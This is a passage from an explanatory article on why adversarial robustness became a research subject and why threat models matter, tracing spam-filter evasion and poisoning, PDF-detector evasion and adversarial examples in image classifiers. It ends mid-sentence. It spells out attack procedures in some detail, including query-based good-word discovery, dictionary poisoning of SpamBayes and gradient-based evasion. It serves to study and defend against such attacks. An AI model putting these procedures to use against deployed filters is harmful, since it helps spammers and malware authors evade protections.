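# Why adversarial robustness became a serious research subject only recently, and why attacker threat models matter

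## Average error, worst-case error and the threat model

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. The model in most of this research is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. Engineers collect examples that people have labelled, such as emails marked "spam" or "legitimate", and a training algorithm adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its answers match most of the labels. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen to make the model err. A few researchers who worked on spam filters took up the subject in the 2000s, and most of the field followed about a decade later. According to Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), the delay occurred because, until about 2013, models made so many mistakes on ordinary inputs that hardly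 anyone was interested in mistakes produced on purpose.

### What a test score predicts

Engineers usually judge a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of labelled examples held back from training that it classifies correctly. Test accuracy predicts accuracy in later use only if the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that the training examples, the test examples and the inputs that arrive in use all come from one source with the same probabilities, and that no example influences which one comes next. That is a lot to assume, but according to *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, the field would be helpless without some assumption of this kind, because data from one source would then be no guide to data from another.

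Suppose a filter misclassifies 100 of 10,000 emails held back from training. Its measured error is 1%, and chance alone would rarely put that figure more than 0.2 percentage points from the true rate, so a user can expect about one wrong decision per hundred emails. For many models, a large enough sample brings the measured error arbitrarily close to the true error, and according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, this holds for any distribution that might have produced the data. But the distribution must stay the same after the test, so the guarantee no longer applies if somebody changes it.

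Goodfellow describes two ways an attacker does this. The attacker can send unusual inputs, such as a stop sign altered so that a vision model misreads it, so that the inputs in use no longer resemble those in the test. Or the attacker can find a single mistake and send it repeatedly, so that the inputs are no longer independent. More thorough ordinary testing does not help. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) points out that cross-validation and bootstrapping, the standard ways of getting a reliable estimate from limited data, only resample what the designer has already collected.

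### A worst case inside the average

Two formulas express the difference. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* an input, *y* its correct label and *D* the distribution of ordinary inputs. The symbol **1**{...} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼 stands for the average.

$$\text{accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}\right]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\min_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\right]$$

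In the lower formula, *d* measures how far the altered input *x′* is from the original, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The minimum is 1 if the classifier is right on every permitted version of the input and 0 otherwise. Suppose a filter classifies 980 of 1,000 test emails correctly, and an attacker may change any five words in each. If some five-word change produces an error for 600 of those 980, accuracy is 98% and robust accuracy is 38%. The two figures are equal when the budget is zero. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) expresses the same idea as an average of worst-case losses. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, that average is one minus robust accuracy.

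A few thousand random inputs are enough to measure a model's accuracy. Measuring robust accuracy requires a search through all the permitted versions of each input, and there are more than 10¹⁹ ways to choose five words to change from a vocabulary of 20,000. For a neural network there is generally no practical way to find the exact worst case, so researchers run an attack algorithm and count an input as robust if the attack fails on it. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, which a list of failed attacks cannot do. A certified defence does give a lower bound, because it comes with a mathematical proof for a given input and budget.

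The robust accuracy formula still covers only small changes an attacker makes to ordinary inputs, but many attackers have more freedom. Suppose a system fails on one input in 10,000. A person who sends it ten ordinary inputs a day will wait about 1,000 days for a failure, on average, and will probably tolerate it. An attacker can send inputs by script. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tries is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is 63% for 10,000 tries and 95% for 30,000. At one try per second, 30,000 tries take eight hours and twenty minutes. Once an input works, the attacker can reuse it and succeed every time, provided the system always gives the same answer to the same input, even though the system is 99.99% accurate on its test.

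The attacker in this example chooses inputs at random, and one who uses information about the model will usually find a failure sooner. Random testing can easily miss the fault. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

### The parts of a threat model

The 63% depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker with only 100 tries would have a chance of about 1%, and one who never learns whether a try worked would not know which input to reuse. A threat model states these conditions, including what attackers want, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence because nobody can test a claim of robustness without it. On its own, "this model is robust" might rule out so little that no experiment could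 contradict it, or it might cover so much that an attacker could refute it by swapping the whole picture for another.

The scheme in *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) begins with the attacker's goal. The attacker may want to slip something past the system while it otherwise works normally (an integrity violation), make it useless to legitimate users (an availability violation), or extract private information from it. It also matters whether any error will do or the attacker needs a specific one. Goodfellow gives the example of a person trying to get past a face recognition lock, who has to be misidentified as someone with access.

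An attacker's knowledge can cover the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all of these. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs, and how much of the output they see varies. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who see the model's numerical scores for each possible output from those who see only the final answer. Biggio and Roli note that every attacker knows something about the model. For example, anyone who attacks an animal classifier knows that its training data contains pictures of animals.

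Capability is what the attacker can change. Attacks that change inputs after training are called evasion, and attacks that change the training data are called poisoning. The limits on these changes depend on the application. Altered malware, for example, must still run. For images, researchers usually set a perturbation budget, which limits the size of the change as measured by a norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a budget of ε means that no pixel may change by more than ε.

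Resources are the computing time, queries and money that the attacker can spend, and they are not a separate heading in Biggio and Roli. Their fourth item is the attack strategy, which they derive from the other three as the solution of a maximisation problem:

$$\mathcal{D}^{*} \in \arg\max_{\mathcal{D}'\in\Phi}\ \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}',\theta)$$

Here 𝒜 expresses the attacker's goal, θ the attacker's knowledge and Φ the set of changes the attacker can make. Writing down a maximum assumes that the attacker can find it, which depends on the attacker's resources, so the stated assumptions should include those resources. Nasr and colleagues explicitly give the attacker a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break.

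One spam filter can face different threat models. For example, a filter might assign every word a weight, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of ordinary mail. It adds up the weights of the words present in an email and a constant, and lets the email through if the total is below zero. One attacker wants to get spam past this filter, while another wants to make it so unreliable that people switch it off.

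| | Evading the filter | Poisoning the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Spam passes as legitimate mail | Legitimate mail lands in the spam folder |
| Knowledge | Every word weight and the threshold | A large vocabulary of common words |
| Capability | Add or disguise up to *n* words in each spam message | Send messages that the operator later uses for training |
| Resources | Enough computing to sort a word list | Enough messages to form a noticeable share of the training data |

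Biggio and colleagues studied evasion. An attacker who knows the filter's weights works from the largest to the smallest in absolute value, adding words that count towards legitimacy and misspelling words that count towards spam, until the allowance of *n* changes runs out. This is provably the best attack on this filter. The researchers trained eight filters on 10,000 real emails and tested them on another 10,000. The filters combined two types of linear classifier with four vocabulary sizes, from 1,000 to 20,000 words. Without an attack, all eight did about equally well, so a designer with only those results could have picked any of them. As *n* grew, their performance diverged, and one filter, a logistic regression with 20,000 words, stayed ahead of the rest throughout. But after 30 to 50 changed words per message, depending on the filter, every spam email in the test got through.

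None of this applies to an attacker who wants to ruin the filter. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* describes a dictionary attack, in which the attacker sends messages that contain a very large set of words. If the operator labels these messages as spam and retrains the filter on them, it starts to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and to block ordinary mail. In a targeted version, the attacker knows some of the words in a particular legitimate email and puts them in the messages so that the filter will block that email.

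The best choice of model can depend on how much poisoned training data the designer should expect. Biggio and colleagues compared two settings of one parameter in a network intrusion detector. The first performed slightly better without an attack, but fell behind the second once the attacker supplied about 1% of the training data. The second hardly changed until that share passed 30%. The first setting is therefore better if the designer is sure that no attacker can reach 1%, and otherwise the second is better despite its slightly lower accuracy without an attack.

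### Why security assumes that the attacker knows the design

The convention of giving the attacker every word weight comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can change at will, has to stay secret. The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* lists this among the main design principles of modern cryptosystems and contrasts it with "security through obscurity", the hope that nobody will find out how a system works.

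A system's design is hard to keep secret because staff can be bribed and thieves can take equipment and study it. Replacing a leaked design that thousands of people use is slow and expensive, whereas the owner of a leaked key can make a new one. Carlini and colleagues apply this reasoning to machine learning, where they consider a secret legitimate only if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

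A trained model makes a poor secret key because replacing it means training another, which may well share its weaknesses. Adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others trained separately. Goodfellow describes how attackers exploit this by building a substitute model, finding inputs that fool it and sending those to the target. Hiding a model's parameters therefore gives less protection than one might expect. Robustness against a white-box attacker, who knows the parameters, also implies robustness against a black-box attacker with the same goal and capability, but the reverse does not hold. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such a well-informed attacker is the right one to prepare for in practice.

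### Stated limits and artificial limits

Every threat model limits the attacker in some way, and a test has to respect those limits. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that is claimed to withstand changes of up to 1.5 in the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance. Someone who fools the model with a larger change has learned something about how useful the defence is, but has not broken it, because the claim doesn't cover changes of that size.

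An artificial limit is a restriction on the test attacker that a real attacker would not face. It seldom appears in a threat model, because whoever runs the test usually has not noticed it. Two examples are a small search budget and ignorance of the defence. A static test has the second limit because it uses a fixed list of attacks collected before the defence existed. An adaptive attack avoids it because the attacker designs the attack after the defence is fixed, knowing how the defence works.

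Goodfellow writes that if the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. His example is the distorted-text puzzle on websites. The puzzle's designer is the attacker, trying to fool a neural network, and has to choose a puzzle before anyone trains a network on it. Programs have been able to solve such puzzles since 2013. If the defender moves first, it is extremely difficult for the defender to win. In a static test the attacker moves first, but in deployment the defender does, because the system has to stay fixed while attackers study it.

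Biggio and Roli recount how a poorly suited attack misled two careful researchers about the robustness of their own detector. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of the malicious files past a nonlinear version of the detector, and they supposed that the nonlinearity made it robust. But the attack was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio and his co-workers then designed one for nonlinear classifiers, which follows the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest, and it succeeded. Šrndić and Laskov later used that attack themselves and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

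Limits on an attacker's computing power need the same care. Nasr and colleagues accept that some defences rest on computational difficulty, as ciphers do, but not if a cluster of graphics processors can break the defence in 24 hours. The same limit can be fair in one test and artificial in another. If a company cuts off each user after 100 queries, a 100-query limit may be realistic, at least as long as opening a second account is hard. But if a researcher stops the search after 100 queries because computing time is expensive, the limit reflects the researcher's budget rather than a restriction on real attackers.

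## 2004 to 2013: attackers studied in spam filtering, ordinary mistakes everywhere else

Much of the early research on adversarial robustness came from spam filtering, where attackers were already at work. The first statistical filters caught spam well, but spammers soon learned to add words typical of ordinary mail and to disguise suspicious ones, as in "vi@gra". Operators adjusted their filters, and in 2005, according to Biggio and Roli, spammers began to put their text inside attached images, which filters that analysed only text could not read. Operators responded with signatures of known spam images and with character recognition software, and spammers then added random noise to the images to defeat the software. Other tricks exploited a detail of one program. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) describes an attack on POPFile, which counted every repetition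 of a word in a message, while some rival filters counted the word only once.

### Spam filtering as a game

Most data mining methods of the time assumed that the process producing the data did not depend on the classifier. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) instead modeled classification as a game between the classifier's designer and an adversary. Methods for data that drift over time already existed, but they did not cover changes that someone makes in response to the classifier.

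Each player in the game has costs and gains. The designer loses far more by blocking a legitimate email than by letting a spam message through. The spammer gains when spam arrives but pays for every change to a message, because a heavily altered advertisement may no longer sell anything. The designer moves first and trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word as though the words were independent. The spammer then looks for the cheapest set of changes *S* that gets a message *x* through:

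$$\min_{S}\ \sum_{i\in S} W_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i \ \ge\ \text{gap}(x)$$

Here *W*ᵢ is the cost of changing word *i*, Δᵢ is how much that change lowers the spam score, and gap(*x*) is how far the message's score is above the threshold. The spammer makes the changes only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. A designer who knows the spammer's costs can therefore work out which spam messages a spammer would have turned into a given email. For each email that arrives, the improved filter adds up the probabilities of all those messages and uses the total to decide whether to block it.

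Dalvi and colleagues tested this on the archive of a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481. The improved filter missed 93 under the same attack and blocked no legitimate mail.

That result assumes a spammer who knows everything about the ordinary filter but does not know that the designer has replaced it. Similar artificial limits on the attacker later made many tests of defences misleading. The researchers also ran the game for several rounds, although the spammer still modelled each new filter as naive Bayes. When the spammer could only add words, the game never reached a stable state. Once the spammer overused a word, the retrained filter treated it as a sign of spam. The spammer then dropped the word, and after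 the next retraining the filter treated it as a sign of legitimate mail again.

### Five word weights

Naive Bayes filters and maximum entropy (logistic regression) filters both consist of a list of word weights and a threshold. The five-word example below shows how added words can get a spam message past the filter. In a naive Bayes filter, each weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail.

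| Word | Weight | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| pharmacy | +2.0 | 7.4 times as common in spam |
| free | +1.2 | 3.3 times as common in spam |
| meeting | −1.5 | 4.5 times as common in legitimate mail |
| attached | −0.9 | 2.5 times as common in legitimate mail |
| thanks | −0.6 | 1.8 times as common in legitimate mail |

The filter adds a constant of −0.5 and blocks every message whose total is zero or more. A spammer who knows the weights takes an advertisement for a free pharmacy offer and adds words to it, starting with those that lower the total most.

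| Words in the message | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| free, pharmacy | 1.2 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.7 | blocked |
| + meeting | 1.2 | blocked |
| + attached | 0.3 | blocked |
| + thanks | −0.3 | delivered |

The advertisement has not changed, and the three extra words can go below it, where few people will read them. If the spammer can also misspell words, two changes are enough. Writing "ph4rmacy" lowers the total by 2.0 to 0.7, and adding "meeting" lowers it to −0.8.

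Most spammers do not know the weights, but Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), showed how they can find good words by sending test messages and checking which ones arrive. The spammer begins with one legitimate message and one spam message. They remove words from the legitimate message and add words from the spam message, one at a time, until the filter blocks the result. The last two messages differ by a single word, with one just below the threshold and the other just above it, like the message with a total of 0.3 in the example. The spammer can then add any dictionary word to the blocked message and resend it. If the message arrives, that word must have a negative weight.

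This search finds good words but does not rank them. To rank them, the spammer first collects bad words by adding dictionary words to the message just below the threshold and noting which ones get it blocked. The spammer then adds one bad word and one good word to the message just above the threshold. If the message gets through, the good word outweighs the bad one. Repeating this with different bad words leaves only the strongest good words.

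Lowd and Meek trained two filters on half a million Hotmail messages that users had labelled. The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, and the number of test messages needed to find those words.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common in public texts, rare in spam | 112 words, no tests | 149 words, no tests |
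| First good words found by testing | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. Spammers who could not test messages found it slightly harder to fool, but those who could found it much easier, because it gave a few words very large negative weights. The better choice of filter therefore depended on what the attacker knew. Adding random dictionary words to a message made the filters more likely to catch it, because so much spam already contained random words that they had become a mild sign of spam.

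Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the target. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, they called it unrealistic to assume, as Dalvi and colleagues had, that the attacker has perfect knowledge.

Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining to be an effective remedy. With the best words, the attack reduced the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99.9% for maximum entropy. After retraining on the altered spam, both filters again blocked about as much as before the attack. But the spammers were still using word lists compiled against the old filters. Lowd and Meek assume "(and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

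### Attacks through the training data

Retraining also lets attackers influence the filter, because the new training data include messages they wrote. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced a taxonomy that covers both kinds of attack. It classifies attacks by whether the attacker influences the training data (a causative attack) or only studies the finished system (an exploratory attack), whether the attacker targets particular inputs or any that will do, and whether the aim is to get something past the system or to make it unusable. These three distinctions give eight types of attack. Adding good words to spam, for example, is an exploratory attack meant to get something past the filter. Biggio and Roli later based the scheme of goals, knowledge and capabilities in their survey on this taxonomy.

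Barreno and colleagues also proposed defences, which they described as speculative. One was to penalise complex models during training so that a few malicious examples could not distort the result so easily. They warned that legitimate data would also have less influence, and that the model would adapt more slowly to real changes.

Two years later, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, described a causative attack on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Practitioners had already discussed the idea, and Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed an experiment in which a poisoned filter blocked more legitimate mail. In the SpamBayes study, the attacker could write the body of an email but not its header, and the operator always labelled the attacker's emails as spam. Those labels were correct,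 so an operator who checked them would have found no errors.

SpamBayes gives each word *w* a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). Before some smoothing, the score is

$$\text{score}(w)=\frac{s(w)}{s(w)+h(w)}$$

where *s*(*w*) is the share of spam emails in the training data that contain the word, and *h*(*w*) is the same share for legitimate emails. Take a word that occurs in 10 of 5,000 spam emails and 50 of 5,000 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.17. If an attacker sends 101 emails that contain this word, and the operator adds them to the training data as spam, the score rises to 0.69. One email can hold an entire dictionary, so 101 emails can do this to tens of thousands of words at once.

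In the experiment, the attacker put the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups into each email. With 101 such emails added to 10,000 ordinary ones, about 1% of the training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most users would turn the filter off. But the attacker's emails were enormous. At 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the ordinary mail combined, so an operator who looked at message size would probably have noticed.

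Nelson and colleagues also tried to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. They sent 300 emails to a mailbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target email, the filter changed its classification of that email in 60% of cases, though they tested only 20 target emails.

As a defence, the researchers trained small filters with and without each new message and discarded the message if it reduced accuracy too much. On a validation set of 50 emails, every dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these values therefore caught every dictionary message and no ordinary spam. It did not catch the messages aimed at a single future email, because they had little effect on how the filter classified mail the operator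 already had.

### From word lists to gradients

Attacks on linear filters are easy to plan because each word has the same effect on every message. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of one change can depend on all the others. By the early 2010s, the idea that this made nonlinear classifiers safer was becoming popular, and it was why Šrndić and Laskov were confident in their PDF detector. In 2013, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, described a method that worked on both linear and nonlinear classifiers.

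The attacker tries to make the classifier's score *g*(*x*) as low as possible while staying within a distance *d*_max of the original malicious sample. This requires the gradient of *g*, which lists how much the score changes in response to a small change in each feature. For a linear filter, the gradient is the list of word weights. For a nonlinear classifier, it varies from one input to the next, so the attacker computes it, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and repeats this from the new point. If a step goes beyond *d*_max, the attacker moves back to the edge of the permitted region. The search ends when further steps barely lower the score.

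Biggio and colleagues do not stop as soon as the score crosses the threshold, because the defender could undo such a narrow success by moving the threshold slightly. A low score can mislead the attacker as well. The search may wander into a region with hardly any training examples, where the score says little about how the real classifier will behave. They therefore gave the attacker a second objective, which rewards resemblance to known legitimate samples:

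$$\min_x\ \hat g(x)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}$$

In this formula, *x*⁰ is the original malicious sample, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are legitimate samples. The function *k* is large when *x* is close to a sample, *h* sets how close it has to be, and λ sets how much this closeness counts. A larger λ makes success more likely, but the attacker usually has to change more features to reach the same score.

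The hat on *g* means that the attacker may have only an estimate. An attacker who cannot look inside the target can get one by training a substitute model on similar data that the target has labelled. The method requires a score that varies smoothly enough to have a gradient, which support vector machines (a common type of classifier) and neural networks usually provide.

Malicious PDF files were harder for attackers to disguise than spam, because an attacker can add content to a file but cannot safely remove any. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, attackers could still get past a linear support vector machine by adding fewer than ten keywords, and the nonlinear detectors also failed. Biggio and Roli say that the 2013 paper contained the first adversarial examples against nonlinear classifiers of handwritten digits.

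### Image recognition before 2013

Computer vision researchers were still struggling to classify ordinary photographs. From 2010 to 2017, teams competed each year in the ImageNet challenge, training classifiers on about 1.2 million labelled photographs to sort new photographs into 1,000 categories. The usual measure is the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct category is not among the classifier's five best guesses. The figures up to 2014 come from the organisers' report, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the 2015 figure comes from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

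| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |

According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep network, a neural network with many layers, in the ImageNet competition in 2010 or 2011. AlexNet was the only one entered in 2012, and it beat the runner-up by almost ten percentage points. In 2013, the vast majority of entries were deep networks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* puts a trained human's error rate at about 5%, and the winning system first did better than that in 2015.

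Goodfellow attributes the late start to this history, in which mistakes were "the rule, not the exception". In 2010, the best ImageNet classifier failed on more than a quarter of ordinary photographs, even with five guesses. If someone had altered a photograph to make the classifier fail, the mistake would not have been surprising, because the classifier was so often wrong anyway. The obvious way to improve it was to reduce its mistakes on ordinary photographs.

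Goodfellow's dates fit only roughly. He puts human-level performance on several benchmarks at about 2013, and late that year researchers reported that nearly invisible changes could fool deep networks. But the best ImageNet classifier of 2013 still missed about one photograph in nine. So a classifier could be accurate enough for an error on a seemingly unchanged picture to look strange without being as accurate as a person. Goodfellow also warns against taking "human-level" too literally, since people are bad at some ImageNet categories, such as the dhole (a wild dog), and the test photographs are tidier than the ones people take with their phones.

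### Other reasons for the delay

Spam research is evidence against the view that frequent errors were enough to discourage interest in attacks. The filter that Dalvi and colleagues attacked in 2004 missed almost 20% of spam even before the attack, but they studied the attack anyway. They had a reason that vision researchers lacked, because spammers were making money from the errors. This suggests that interest depended on whether a system had opponents. *Adversarial Classification* lists many applications that did, including fraud detection, network intrusion detection, web search and aerial surveillance, but a benchmark of labelled photographs had none.

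Vision researchers didn't look for attacks before 2013 because they had no opponents. That doesn't explain why they started, since criminals hadn't begun attacking image classifiers in large numbers that year. Biggio and Roli write that the researchers who found the problem in deep networks were trying to understand what the networks had learned. The researchers expected that changing a network's answer would require a visible change to the object or the background, but an almost imperceptible one was enough. Goodfellow's explanation fits this better. When attackers profit from errors, researchers have a reason to study attacks however inaccurate the system is. Vision researchers had no such attackers, but a strange failure in an otherwise accurate system gave them another reason.

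Another possible reason is that security researchers and machine learning researchers published in different places, but the evidence for this is limited. *Adversarial Classification* appeared at a major data mining conference, and in 2007 NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, held a workshop on learning in adversarial environments. *The Security of Machine Learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), which surveys the attacks known by then, appeared in the journal *Machine Learning*. Many deep learning researchers apparently missed this work, because Biggio and Roli list several techniques that deep learning researchers later reinvented, including attacks through a substitute model. Separate reading habits can explain why people repeated old work, but probably not why they had shown so little interest before.

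It may also have mattered that gradient attacks take little computation only when the model has a usable gradient. Before 2013, according to Biggio and colleagues, published evasion methods were limited to linear classifiers and a related class with convex decision regions. Decision trees have no gradient, so an attacker needs a more complicated method or a substitute model. Deep networks are well suited to the attack because engineers already compute gradients to train them. But support vector machines and small neural networks also had gradients, and both were in use for years before anyone attacked them this way. The spread of deep networks therefore helps explain why the research grew so quickly after 2013 more than why it had not begun earlier.

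It is hard to tell from dates alone whether robustness became a serious subject because image classifiers had become accurate or because they had become easy to attack, since the same networks brought both changes within about three years. The best available evidence is the spam research, which suggests that accuracy mattered mainly in fields without an attacker.

### When the field began

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial machine learning began in 2014, when adversarial examples in deep networks became widely known. They trace the field back to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and mention even earlier work on fake fingerprints that fooled biometric scanners. The name was also in use before 2014. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, grew out of a 2010 talk and already described the subject as "an emerging field of study". There is little disagreement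 about who published first, since Goodfellow acknowledges that Biggio's group published its gradient attack earlier in 2013 than the deep learning researchers published theirs, although he has a 2012 email about the latter.

The dispute is mostly about what marks the start of the field. Biggio and Roli are right to date it to 2004 at the latest if it started with its first attacks, threat models and defences, but the date is about 2014 if it started when researchers outside security took it up in large numbers. Biggio and Roli's own figures are consistent with the later date. They counted more than 150 papers on countermeasures and related questions in the two years before their survey, and they describe the attention since 2014 as considerable.

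When Goodfellow gave his explanation in June 2018, most researchers working on adversarial examples could have said that the subject was only four or five years old, counting from the discovery in deep networks. Research on attackers in spam filtering was already fourteen years old. By 2026 the two are about thirteen and twenty-two years old, so the subject is no longer young by either count.

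## 2013 to 2017: accurate image classifiers that fail on almost unchanged pictures

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make accurate image classifiers fail by changing a picture so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. They called the altered pictures "adversarial examples", a term still in use.

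### Searching for the smallest change

To a classifier, a picture is a list of *n* numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel of a grey picture and three for each pixel of a colour one. Szegedy and colleagues took a picture *x* and a wrong label *l*, and looked for the smallest change *r* that would make the classifier *f* answer *l*:

$$\min_r\ \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^n$$

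The second condition keeps the result a valid picture. The first is awkward, because the label jumps from one value to another and gives the search no direction to follow. The researchers therefore replaced it with the loss, a number that falls smoothly as the network comes closer to answering *l*:

$$\min_r\ c\,\|r\|+\text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^n$$

The larger *c* is, the more the calculation favours a small change over the wrong label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the rest of the procedure as a search for the *c* that gives the closest adversarial example. The calculation resembles training, except that the network's parameters stay fixed while the picture changes. It finds only an approximate minimum, so a smaller change may exist.

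Szegedy and colleagues tried this on small networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, on AlexNet, and on a network with about a billion parameters trained on 10 million images from YouTube. They found an adversarial example for every picture they tried. For AlexNet, the average change over 64 pictures was 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. AlexNet gave the label "ostrich" to every example in one published column, although the pictures showed different things.

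Random changes did far less harm than deliberate ones. One digit network had a 1.5% error rate on ordinary test images, but changes of about 0.065 per pixel, chosen to fool it, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise about fifteen times as large, with a standard deviation of 1, made the digits hard for people to read, yet the network still classified 51% correctly. Simple linear classifiers also failed, at changes of 0.06 to 0.14, so the weakness did not depend on having many layers.

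### Examples that fool other networks

The researchers had expected each network to have its own weak points, caused by chance details of its training. To check, they split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000. They trained networks A and B, with different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, with A's layer sizes, on the second. Then they altered test images to fool A and tested all three networks on them. The table shows the share of images that each network misclassified.

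| Test images | A | B (same data, other sizes) | C (other data, same sizes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Smallest change that fools A (about 0.06) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

With the smallest changes, few of the adversarial examples made for A fooled C, which shared no training images with A. When the researchers enlarged the changes, 43% of the examples fooled C, while noise of the same size had almost no effect. Researchers now call the ability of adversarial examples to fool other models "transfer".

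Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation. They suggested that adversarial examples might resemble the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every number even though a number picked at random is almost never rational. That would explain why ordinary tests miss adversarial examples, but not why two networks fail on the same ones.

### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

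A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause was much simpler. Their argument begins with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results. A change η moves the score by the sum of all *w*ᵢη*ᵢ*. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker gains most by moving every value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Each value then contributes ε|*w*ᵢ|, and with an average weight size of *w̄*, the score moves by

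$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon|w_i|=\varepsilon\,\bar w\,n$$

The effect grows with *n*, the number of values, even though the limit on each value stays the same. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and each value may change by 8/255 (about 3% of the range from black to full brightness), the aligned change moves the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96.

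If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. The aligned change moves it √3,072, or about 55, times as far, although both changes alter every value by the same amount. If the picture's score starts at 0.5 and the classifier changes its answer below zero, the aligned change takes the score to −0.46. A random change would have to move the score almost 29 times as far as it typically does to reach zero. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the aligned change moves the score 388 times as far as a typical random one.

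A deep network isn't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers design networks to behave in fairly linear ways because this makes them easier to train. For a small enough change, the training cost *J* of a network with parameters θ is roughly

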